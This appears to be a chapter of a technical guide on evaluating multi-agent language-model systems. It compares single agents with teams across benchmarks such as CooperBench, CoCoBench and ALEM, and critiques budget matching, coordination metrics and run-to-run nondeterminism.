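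A team can also lose because each member has only part of the context, and whatever a member leaves out of its messages is lost to the others. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a formal version of this argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Then

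*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

The best decision based on *C* is at least as good as the best one based on the messages *M*, because an agent with *C* could write the messages itself and then decide as the team would have. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of *C*, which real models often don't. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text a model received. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with random ones, a single agent still did better than a team that worked through the question in steps, but at 70 per cent the team did better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

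The comparison also assumes that both arms start with the same information. In a shared-state environment, three robots in three rooms see things that one robot would have to walk around to find. That is an advantage of having a team, but it isn't evidence that the robots coordinate.

### Choosing a budget

An evaluator can give both arms the same amount of time, tokens, model calls, environment actions or money, and the choice of which to match can determine which arm wins. Suppose a hypothetical warehouse has a long queue of identical jobs. A single agent needs 2 minutes, 10,000 tokens, 10 model calls, 10 actions and 10 cents per job. A team of three needs a total of 1 minute, 15,000 tokens, 18 calls, 8 actions and 12 cents per job. The team uses less time and fewer actions because its members work in parallel and walk less, but it uses more tokens, calls and money because they have to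 read and write messages.

| Budget for each arm | Jobs done by one agent | Jobs done by the team | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 | 20 | Which arm gets more done before a deadline? |
| 150,000 tokens | 15 | 10 | Does it pay to divide a fixed amount of computation among several agents? |
| 180 model calls | 18 | 10 | Which arm gets more out of each decision? |
| 240 environment actions | 24 | 30 | Which arm needs less movement, fuel or material? |
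| $6 | 60 | 50 | Which arm should a customer buy at today's prices? |

Matching the arms' token budgets is usually the best way to attribute a difference to the organisation and not to computation. The number of calls is a rougher measure, because a one-word reply counts as much as a page of reasoning. Calls are also hard to equalise when the protocol sets the number of decisions, as in DESBench. Time depends on how busy the servers are, and cost depends on prices, which may change.

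A budget of environment steps would favour the team if, as in DPBench's simultaneous mode, every agent can act in each step.

The size of the budget also matters. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require a chain of facts, and limited the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, each member passes its result to the next. In the debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other.

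| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The recommendation depends on the budget tested, because debate beats a single agent at 100 tokens, the smallest budget, but loses to it at 1,000. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token result because models produce hardly any useful reasoning in so few tokens. At the largest budgets, the single agent leads the debate by less than one point.

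However, they matched the token limit, not the number of tokens each arm used. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 217 and 286 as a single agent and between 483 and 565 as a sequential team, depending on the group of questions. When they asked the single agent to analyse the question more fully before answering, its score rose from 33.1 to 35.4 per cent. Evaluators should therefore report each arm's token use as well as its limit.

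### The scaling study

Kim and colleagues set out to hold prompts, tools and computation equal across a much wider range of tasks. The latest version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs without checking them.
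- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to each other.

In four of the six benchmarks, agents' actions change an inventory, a set of business records, a code repository or a computer system, so agents share a state if they all work on the same copy. The other two, Finance Agent and BrowseComp-Plus, have no state that agents can change, and agents answer questions by searching and reading. The table gives the single agent's average score and the change in that score for two of the teams.

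| Benchmark | Can actions change the state? | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | No | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | No | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | Yes | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | Yes | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
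| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | Yes | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Decentralised teams gained the most of any team type on WorkBench (5.6 per cent) and BrowseComp-Plus (9.2 per cent). Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, the change was −0.3 per cent.

These are relative changes, calculated by subtracting the single agent's score from the team's and dividing the result by the single agent's score. The study's design sets the best single-agent baseline as the reference, but the published percentages use the single agents' average. Dividing by a low score makes a change look larger, which is why the 80.8 per cent gain on Finance Agent is a smaller change in percentage points (28) than the 70.0 per cent loss on PlanCraft (40).

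The largest gain was on a benchmark where agents cannot affect one another's options. The independent team, whose members never communicate, still gained 57 per cent there, so about seven-tenths of the centralised team's improvement did not require interaction between agents.

The matching is also less exact than Kim and colleagues' description suggests. They report equal limits on total iterations and an equal average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But their settings allow a single agent 10 iterations, a decentralised team 27 (three agents, three rounds, three iterations each) and a centralised team 45, not counting the orchestrator. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team took 27.7. The two succeeded about equally often overall, but the centralised team had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that it used about three times as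 many tokens. The reported 4,800 may cover only some of the tokens.

This weakens the evidence for gains more than the evidence for losses. Extra computation might explain part of the improvement on Finance Agent, but it probably doesn't explain the worse results on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams on PlanCraft created unnecessary subtasks to divide among agents. One agent looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could see, and a third did the crafting, which a single agent could do in three turns. The teams' computation was also split into short rounds of three iterations per agent, which may have hurt them on longer recipes.

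Their most robust finding is that teams stop improving on a single agent once that agent scores above about 45 per cent. Chance could produce some of this pattern, because a lucky run by the single agent raises the baseline and so lowers the team's apparent gain. This risk is greatest on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each combination had only 20 tasks and a typical margin of error of 20 points.

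### CooperBench

Most of those benchmarks were built for one agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 programming tasks designed to create conflicts between two agents. Each task involves adding two compatible features to the same open-source code, but in 77 per cent of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code. In the cooperative arm, each agent writes one feature in its own copy of the code and can send messages to the other. The harness then merges their work, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests. In the solo arm, one agent writes both features.

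Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. A shortage of computation probably didn't cause the gap, because each agent could take up to 100 actions, giving a pair up to 200, and raising the limit didn't improve the results. Exchanging messages reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to the success rate. In one failure, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

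According to CooperBench's documentation, the two arms have the same total workload, but they have different information. The solo agent reads both feature descriptions and sees all its own changes, while each agent in a pair reads only its own description and can't see its partner's code. The performance gap between the arms therefore includes the effect of splitting the context as well as any failure to coordinate. An extra arm in which both agents read both descriptions would help separate these effects.

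The CooperBench project reran the tasks with GPT-5.5 in May 2026. One arm was a pair with shared version control, which lets agents fetch and merge each other's code. Another was a structured team with a lead, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad. The project also tested this team without a component it calls "protocol". Some runs produced no result, so the table includes the range of pass rates possible if all 652 had finished.

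| Arm | Passed | Pass rate | Possible range over 652 tasks | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with shared version control | 329 of 645 | 51% | 50.5–51.5% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 55.5% | 3 min 50 s |
| Structured team | 390 of 636 | 61% | 59.8–62.3% | 4 min 23 s |
| Structured team without "protocol" | 403 of 651 | 62% | 61.8–62.0% | 4 min 6 s |

The missing runs cannot change the order of the first three arms. They could reverse the order of the last two, because the full team has 16 missing results and the team without "protocol" has one. Even so, the results show no sign that the "protocol" component helps, so it would be wrong to credit it with the team's lead over a single agent.

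The component name "protocol" is confusing, because the lead, the task list and the scratchpad are also part of the coordination protocol in the wider sense, and they stayed in place when "protocol" was removed. A smaller test suggests that the shared records, meaning the task list and the scratchpad, matter more than "protocol". The full team passed 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list, 15 of 46 without the scratchpad and 35 of 50 without "protocol". All these teams had a lead, so the test doesn't show how much the lead contributes.

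The lead probably contributes a good deal, because it combines the two features into one working program, which nobody does in the plain pair. If the plain pair's changes conflict, the harness keeps only the first agent's, and the pair fails because the second feature is missing. Conflicts arose in 56 per cent of plain pairs. In another 32 per cent, the two agents submitted identical code, often after copying each other until only one feature was left.

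The structured team also uses more computation than the solo agent. Its second member typically finishes after 2 minutes 12 seconds and its lead after 4 minutes 23 seconds, for a total of about 6.6 minutes of agent time. The solo agent takes 3.8 minutes, and it ran on busier machines. The project recorded no tokens or costs for these runs, so they show that the structured team solves more tasks and takes a little longer, but not that it would still solve more with an equal token budget. A useful extra arm would give the solo agent a second phase to rerun the tests and repair its work.

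### Pooled information or central control

CoCoBench's central planner sees what every agent sees and makes all the decisions, like the single controller used to test environments. Comparing it with separate agents therefore changes both information and control. On 240 household tasks, Chen and colleagues found that a central planner succeeded 48.0 per cent of the time, averaged over four models. Separate agents succeeded 39.6 per cent of the time with a shared message channel and 36.7 per cent without one, so messages closed about a quarter of the gap between agents without messages and the central planner.

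Chen and colleagues attribute the central planner's advantage to pooling the agents' observations and histories. That is plausible, but a single planner also can't disagree with itself about who should fetch the knife. A two-by-two design separates these explanations:

| | Each agent decides for itself | One agent decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| **Own observations only** | Separate agents: 36.7% | A leader that gives orders based on what it sees: not tested |
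| **Everyone's observations** | Separate agents that each see everything: not tested | Central planner: 48.0% |

The bottom-left arm would be the most informative addition. If it also scored about 48 per cent, pooled information alone would explain the gap. If it scored about 37 per cent, the information would be of little use without a single decision-maker.

*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design, crossing central and separate planning with full and partial observability on household tasks from *PARTNR* (2024). But "full observability" there means that the planner has the locations of the objects. The central planner also has the state of both robots, while a separate planner has no information about what its partner is doing. Moving from separate to central planning therefore adds information even in the fully observable arms.

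*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) kept control of the two agents separate and varied only the information and the prompt. The agents, a robot and a simulated human, worked on 1,000 PARTNR tasks with four models. The study ran all eight combinations of three factors: whether an agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room, whether the two automatically pooled what they knew about objects whenever they met, and whether the prompt asked each agent to predict its partner's next action.

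Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model. Pooling object knowledge cut the number of simulation steps by up to 25 per cent but hardly changed the success rate. For the weakest model, pooled object knowledge without a view of the partner was the worst combination. This may be because the pooled records didn't include which agent had moved an object, so objects seemed to have moved by themselves. Predictions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

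The first two factors overlap slightly, since an agent that could see its partner also received whatever the partner could see at that moment. Still, facts about objects and facts about a teammate had different effects in the experiment, so "more information" is too broad a description of an arm.

### Giving a control group all the facts

Social psychologists have a standard test of whether groups pool information, the hidden-profile task, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Every member knows some facts that favour a wrong option and also has private facts. The right option becomes clear only when the group combines the private facts. In a control group, every member gets all the facts from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups talk much more about shared facts than private ones, and choose correctly less often than groups with full information.

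For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people: a city across a bridge, a town through a tunnel, or a hill. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but the road up the hill is still open.

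Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time, while teams with divided facts did so 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion. The teams' lower score therefore can't be explained by the problems simply being too hard for the models. Li and colleagues also applied this control when selecting new tasks, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time without them, before any discussion.

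But the two arms differ in more than information, because the control agents answered alone and the others answered after a discussion. Discussion itself might do harm, for example by leading agents to agree too quickly. In another experiment that addresses this, Li and colleagues kept the teams and the discussion but had the harness add each agent's facts to its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once everyone had them, so their main failure was not bringing them up.

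More computation did not make up for splitting the facts among agents. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 teams were right 10.8 per cent of the time after 5 rounds of discussion, 23.3 per cent after 15 and 13.3 per cent after 20. Telling them to share everything raised accuracy to 46.7 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for agents with all the facts. Structuring the discussion helped more. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent when each agent had to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, and then sum up the evidence before voting.

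Agents in these tasks only talk and vote, so they have no shared state to change. A designer can add the same control to a shared-state benchmark by running each instance twice, once with the facts divided among the agents and once with every agent given all of them. A third arm can use a central controller with the same facts.

On the cargo bridge, a controller that knows both loads averages 3.25. Two unnamed carriers that follow the same rule can average at most 2.69, even if both know both loads. They do as well as the controller when the loads differ, but when the loads are the same they have no way to settle who goes first. If such a pair averaged 2.2 when each carrier knew only its own load and had to tell the other, supplying both loads would recover up to 0.49 of the 1.05 gap to the controller. The remaining 0.56 would be lost because the carriers have no rule for breaking ties.

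## Scoring coordination apart from task success

Even when two arms differ only in their protocol, a success rate doesn't show how the better team succeeded. Suppose the carriers on the plain bridge get three steps instead of two. One team crosses in order and finishes after the second step. Another blocks itself once, then crosses in order. Both score 2, and only a count of blocked moves distinguishes them. A third team might have an excellent plan and still score 0 because neither carrier can find the bridge.

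Both problems appear in CoCoBench's household tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1 per cent of them, but only 47.2 per cent of its runs were legal, meaning that no robot used a forbidden skill or tried an action before its preconditions were met. At least a quarter of its successful runs must therefore have contained a violation. By contrast, 96.3 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's runs were legal, but only 78.5 per cent succeeded. Some failures had little to do with teammates. Chen and colleagues found that the five open-weight models ended an average of 17.5 per cent of their runs by failing to follow the rules for submitting an action.

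A designer can score coordination separately by splitting the reward, counting particular events, or measuring how the team divides its work during the task.

### Splitting the reward

In ALEM, a team earns the reward for each achievement once per episode, whichever agent unlocks it. Tessera and colleagues report separately the percentages of the ordinary and coordination rewards that a team earns. The total score is a weighted average of the two, with 58 per cent of the weight on ordinary tasks, so a team can make up for poor coordination by gathering and fighting well.

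The table gives both percentages at all three difficulty levels. The script controls all three players and can read the entire game state. The human players were three of the authors, who played one session on Easy and one on Hard.

| Team | Ordinary: Easy | Medium | Hard | Coordination: Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 23.4 | 17.5 |
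| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 11.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 21.0 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| Script with full information | 27.1 | 25.7 | 7.3 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 17.0 |
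| Three people | 25.3 | – | 24.4 | 28.3 | – | 18.9 |

On Hard, GPT-5.4 teams earned twice the ordinary reward of Gemma 4 26B teams but less than half their coordination reward. The GPT-5.4 agents did interact, trading more than any other model's agents (49 times per episode, against 29 for Gemini), but ALEM has no achievement for trading. A coordination score based on achievements covers only the joint actions that the designers chose to include.

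The newest of the 13 models date from April 2026 and none is a Claude model, so the ranking is probably out of date. The method should last longer, particularly for finding out what a part of the harness does. On Hard, Tessera and colleagues removed private notes and reasoning as well as messages, one at a time:

| Removed | Gemini: ordinary | Gemini: coordination | Gemma 4 31B: ordinary | Gemma 4 31B: coordination |
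|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.8 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Messages | 11.6 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Private notes | 13.6 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning | 10.3 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

Removing reasoning hurts performance on all tasks, whereas removing messages hurts mainly the joint ones. (Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so its agents used the lowest setting.) Private notes seem to help only Gemini, and only with coordination. This may be because 69 per cent of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, compared with 33 per cent of Gemma's. Gemma's notes mostly described the current situation.

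Scoring coordination separately also shows that a mixed team can coordinate worse even when its total reward is no lower. The team of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, whose total matched the average of the three single-model teams, scored 2.0 points higher than that average on ordinary tasks and 2.9 lower on coordination. All six mixed teams that Tessera and colleagues tried lost coordination reward, by 3.3 points on average, and five gained ordinary reward. The same few models recur across the teams, so these are not six independent tests. Coordination also varied with which model took which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner, against an average of 11.9 for the single-model teams.

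The gains on ordinary tasks may be partly due to the scoring. Each achievement counts only once, so three agents that tend to do different things can collect more achievements than three that tend to do the same things, even without cooperating.

### Neither account is pure

The ordinary score depends on more than individual skill, so the ordinary and coordination scores don't fully separate skill from coordination. In the same world, Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8 per cent of the ordinary reward when it played alone, 11.4 with teammates, 10.1 once the game had soft roles, and 7.3 in full ALEM on Hard. The differences between neighbouring steps are within the margin of error, but the overall drop is large.

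When the prompt explained only the ordinary rules, Gemma scored 10.1 on ordinary tasks and 0.7 on coordination. When the prompt also included the rules for joint actions and cues about nearby targets, it scored 7.3 on ordinary tasks and 8.8 on coordination. Part of the drop on ordinary tasks may be due to lost time, because agents aren't mining while they wait beside a tree for their teammates.

The coordination score also depends on individual skill, because agents need 10 wood and 5 stone before they can build a shelter together. Gemini earned 7 per cent of the available construction reward, no other language model earned more than 2 per cent, and the agents trained for a billion steps earned none. These scores don't show whether a team never gathered the materials or gathered them and then failed to meet. It would help to report how often a team finished a building when it had the materials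 and was within reach of a site.

### A flat line across difficulty levels

The language models' average total score was 6.1 per cent on Easy, 6.1 on Medium and 6.2 on Hard. Either the difficulty setting has no effect, or most of the teams are so weak that there is a floor effect, in which scores bunch near the bottom of the scale and hide real differences.

The other rows of the table support the floor effect. For agents trained for 100 million steps, coordination reward fell from 20.0 to 5.6 per cent as the difficulty rose, while ordinary reward stayed at about 12, as expected if the setting affects only coordination. The script's coordination reward halved. Tessera and colleagues also report that most language models never got past the game's basic achievements at any difficulty level, so they rarely reached the tasks that the setting makes hardest.

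Gemini's coordination score hardly differed between Easy and Hard, and a floor effect can't explain this because the score was well above the minimum. But Gemini played only ten episodes at each level, and the 95 per cent intervals were wide (12.5 to 23.9 on Easy and 13.5 to 21.5 on Hard), so a real fall of several points could have gone undetected.

The better teams also lost ordinary reward on Hard. The script's reward fell from 27.1 to 7.3 per cent, perhaps because non-specialists on Hard nearly always fail at role-restricted actions, which include some ordinary crafting. For a team that gets far into the game, the setting no longer tests only coordination.

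An evaluator needs a reference policy whose score does fall before interpreting a flat score. If the teams are scoring at the minimum, starting them from a saved state in which they already have tools would let more of them reach the joint tasks.

### Four formulas for events

In CoCoBench, Chen and colleagues compute a coordination score between 0 and 1 for each of the four kinds of task, using the log of what the robots did. Anyone with the log gets the same number, which is an advantage over having a language model judge the teamwork, as Zhu and colleagues do in MultiAgentBench.

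- **Division of work:** *C* = min(1, *M*\*/*M*). *M* is the time the team takes until its last robot finishes, and *M*\* is the time in a reference plan.
- **Order of steps:** *C* = *p*(1 − *v*/*n*). Of *n* operations whose order matters, *v* break the order. The factor *p* is 1 if the whole run is legal and 0.5 otherwise.
- **Exclusive resource:** *C* = (1 − *c*/*a*) × min(1, *M*\*/*L*). Of *a* attempts to take the shared tool, *c* collide with another robot's use of it. *L* is the number of steps the team carries out.
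- **Handover:** *C* = 1 − min(1, (*o* + *w*)/*h*). There are *h* successful handovers, *o* occasions when the side table overflows, and *w* occasions when a robot waits at an empty one.

Suppose several robots share a knife, and the reference plan takes 12 steps. The team tries to take the knife five times, failing once because a teammate is holding it, and finishes in 16 steps. The score is (1 − 1/5) × 12/16 = 0.6.

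Models with very different success rates can have similar coordination scores. Haiku 4.5 completed 89 per cent of the division-of-work tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 38 per cent, but their coordination scores were 0.48 and 0.50.

These formulas also help decide which instances enter the benchmark. Chen and colleagues call the three checks described earlier the placement, oracle and metric gates, and the metric gate requires the reference plan to score close to 1. They wrote 12 plan templates by hand and checked that *M*\* is the shortest possible time for division-of-work tasks, measured in high-level skills. They don't claim this for the other tasks, although the exclusive-resource formula also uses *M*\*.

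The gates don't rule out a badly coordinated plan that scores just as well as a good one. A fourth gate could run teams that coordinate badly on purpose, such as one whose first robot never puts the knife down, and keep only the instances on which these teams score lower.

### What else can move the scores

If two robots have ten steps of work each, *M*\* = 10. Suppose they divide the work perfectly, but one keeps fumbling the potato and needs 20 steps. The team scores 10/20 = 0.5. Another team also scores 0.5 on the same task if one robot does everything in 20 steps while the other stands idle. The formula therefore can't distinguish poor individual skill from poor division of labour. An evaluator could fix this by recording which robot did which job and calculating how long that division would have taken at the reference speed.

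The first violation lowers the order score by more than half, and later ones lower it much less. One violation in 20 operations gives 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and five give 0.375. Four models completed fewer than 5 per cent of these tasks and still scored between 0.41 and 0.45, as one would expect if nearly all their runs had at least one violation but not many. An individual mistake, such as trying to put down an object the robot isn't holding, can also trigger the penalty.

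CoCoBench's main results come from a central planner that moves one robot at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 1.00 on exclusive resources is therefore evidence that one planner can schedule several robots' use of a knife. It is much weaker evidence that several agents could share the knife if each made its own decisions.

To check that the four scores measure different things, Chen and colleagues applied all four formulas to GPT-5.6 Sol's 897 runs and correlated the results. Each correlation used only runs with enough relevant events for both scores. All pairwise correlations were between −0.10 and 0.16, and they conclude that the four abilities are largely distinct.

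The low correlations make it unlikely that the four scores measure the same quantity, but they don't show that each score measures a kind of coordination, since four sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. This model is also a poor choice for the test because it averaged 0.96 or more on three of the four kinds of task, which leaves little variation to correlate. A more convincing check would change one thing and see which scores change. Making a robot slower should not affect the coordination scores, while giving it a partner that won't release the knife should lower only the exclusive-resource score.

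### Measuring how a team assigns its tasks

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) removes the clumsy-robot problem by simplifying the environment. In its Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), tasks are scattered over a grid and all agents start from the same point. Each free agent picks a task, travels to it, works on it for a set number of steps, and cannot switch tasks until it finishes. If several agents pick the same task at once, the nearest keeps it and the others lose that step.

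All agents move at the same speed and see the whole state, every task takes equally long, and nothing blocks the agents' way, so the main challenge left is deciding who takes which task. The reward formula stays the same across nine configurations, which range from 3 to 9 agents, 6 to 100 tasks, and grids of 5 × 3 to 50 × 30.

Suppose five free agents pick tasks A, A, A, B and C. STAT records one conflict (a task that more than one agent picked), two agents forced to idle for a turn, and an assignment diversity of three (the number of different tasks that agents keep). If the agents pick A, A, B, B and C instead, the number of conflicts rises to two, but the other two measures stay the same. The fourth measure, throughput, is the number of tasks completed per step.

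Diversity adds little to this list. In the published results, diversity per agent is almost exactly throughput divided by the number of agents, because each assignment an agent keeps results in one completed task.

Cardei and colleagues trained teams with up to nine learning algorithms per configuration, using five random seeds each, and compared every pair of algorithms. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the average returns were within 1 per cent of each other. Of these, 38 had one team with at least twice as much forced idling as the other, and 9 had teams whose idling or conflicts differed at least fivefold.

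One such pair comes from the configuration with five agents and 50 tasks on the largest grid. MAA2C trains agents with a shared estimate of how well the team is doing, while IQL has each agent learn on its own.

| Measure | MAA2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 2,672 | 2,675 |
| Tasks completed per step | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Conflicts per decision point | 0.032 | 0.124 |
| Agents forced to idle per decision point | 0.033 | 0.218 |

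The IQL agents lost more than six times as many turns to clashes, a difference that doesn't show in the teams' returns.

Those clashes hardly affected the return because they wasted so few turns. At every decision point at least one agent keeps its task, so an episode with 50 tasks has at most 50 decision points. The IQL team therefore lost at most about 11 of its roughly 1,320 turns per episode (five agents for about 265 steps), which is less than 1 per cent. The return was a fair measure for this job, but the difference would matter if the same agents moved to a place where a clash set them back by more than one step.

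In another experiment that fits this reading, Cardei and colleagues retrained three algorithms with a penalty for every agent that lost a clash. Conflicts fell by 22, 12 and 4 per cent, while the return, calculated without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4 per cent. A designer who wants the main score to depend on assignment should make each clash lower that score substantially, for example by having the losers wait ten steps.

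The count of 121 also needs care. MAPPO and IPPO have identical published results in seven of the nine configurations, so many comparisons involving them appear twice. And in the example above, the margin of error on each return is larger than the 1 per cent used to define "similar".

Clashes do more harm in Level-Based Foraging, an older game in which some food is too heavy for one agent to lift. In a two-agent version, MAPPO and IQL earned nearly equal returns of 0.984 and 0.994. But 53 per cent of the MAPPO team's attempts to lift food failed, compared with 19 per cent for IQL, and the IQL team collected food 16 per cent faster.

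### Scores that improve when a team does less

Two carriers that always wait never block each other, so a count of blocked moves ranks them above any team that blocks itself once and then crosses. A warehouse simulation with four robots showed the same problem. The MAPPO team had 0.16 per cent of its forward moves blocked, against 2.27 per cent for the IPPO team, mostly because its robots got little done. They delivered 0.12 shelves per episode, against 2.7 for the IPPO team.

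A ratio can also mislead when its denominator is zero. The log for this warehouse includes the number of steps per delivery, where lower is better, and the software enters 0 when a team delivers nothing. That team then gets the best possible value, so Cardei and colleagues read this figure only alongside the number of deliveries.

CoCoBench's exclusive-resource formula has the same weakness, because *L* counts the steps a team carries out whether or not it finishes. Suppose the team with the 12-step reference plan takes the knife once, without a collision, and gives up after 8 steps with nothing sliced. Its score is (1 − 0) × min(1, 12/8) = 1, compared with 0.6 for the team that did all the slicing in 16 steps.

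This seems to have happened with Cosmos3-Nano, a small model for robotics, which scored 0.86 on exclusive resources while completing 1.7 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 mini completed 10.9 per cent and scored 0.59. Averaged over all four kinds of task, Cosmos3-Nano's runs lasted 12 steps, compared with 31 for GPT-5.4 mini, and its failed runs met only a quarter of their goals, the lowest share of any model. DESBench's holonic protocol similarly achieved its low lateness by leaving late jobs unfinished.

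Dropping runs makes this problem worse. Chen and colleagues exclude a run from the average if it contains no successful handover, no attempt to take the tool, or no operation whose order matters, on the grounds that such runs carry too little information. That makes sense for a run that gave the agents no occasion to coordinate, but a handover task with no handovers is a plain failure of coordination. If a team manages well-paced handovers in 10 runs out of 100, scoring 0.9 each time, and none in the other 90, its published score is 0.9. Counting the 90 as zero gives 0.09.

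The handover formula also divides by the number of handovers a team achieved, not the number the task required, so a team that completes one smooth handover out of three needed gets a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues say that a high coordination score doesn't imply success and that readers should look at both. That advice works for a table with one row per model, but less well once someone sorts the table by coordination score or quotes that score alone. Building the correction into the score is safer, for instance by including the required number of handovers in the formula.

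### Which scores to publish together

Each measure above has some way of looking good for the wrong reason, and for each there is a companion that exposes it.

| Score | Publish with it | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of goals met in failed runs, and the share of runs that were legal | Treating a near miss like a team that gave up, or a rule-breaking win like a clean one |
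| Ordinary and coordination reward | Ordinary reward of one agent alone in the same world | Blaming individual skill for losses that come from having teammates |
| Conflicts and forced idling per opportunity | Number of opportunities, and work completed | Praising a team that avoids clashes by standing still |
| Length of the schedule | Completion rate, with length averaged over completed runs only | Rewarding a short schedule that results from unfinished work |
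| Average coordination score | Number of runs left out, and the average with failures to engage counted as 0 | Flattering a passive team |
| Scores at several difficulty levels | A reference policy whose score changes with difficulty | Mistaking a floor for robustness |

Averages over completed runs can be misleading, because a weak team may complete only the easy instances. When comparing two arms, an evaluator should use only the instances that both completed and report how many there were.

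Combining these measures into one coordination index would require arbitrary weights, and an index can hide opposite changes, as ALEM's total did for the mixed teams. If there is room for only two numbers, the completion rate and the turns lost to clashes per completed task are a reasonable choice for most shared-state environments. A team can't improve its completion rate by doing nothing, and if it completes no tasks, the second measure is undefined, not zero.

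## Deciding whether a difference between protocols is real

The same agents rarely behave identically across runs, so two equally good protocols can get different scores. An evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance can produce before attributing one to the protocol.

### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs identical

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but in practice the text often differs.

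The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server handles requests from many users in batches, and that the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can decide between them, and the model then continues from a different text.

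Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. Evaluators can make this change only if they run the model themselves, and it slows the model.

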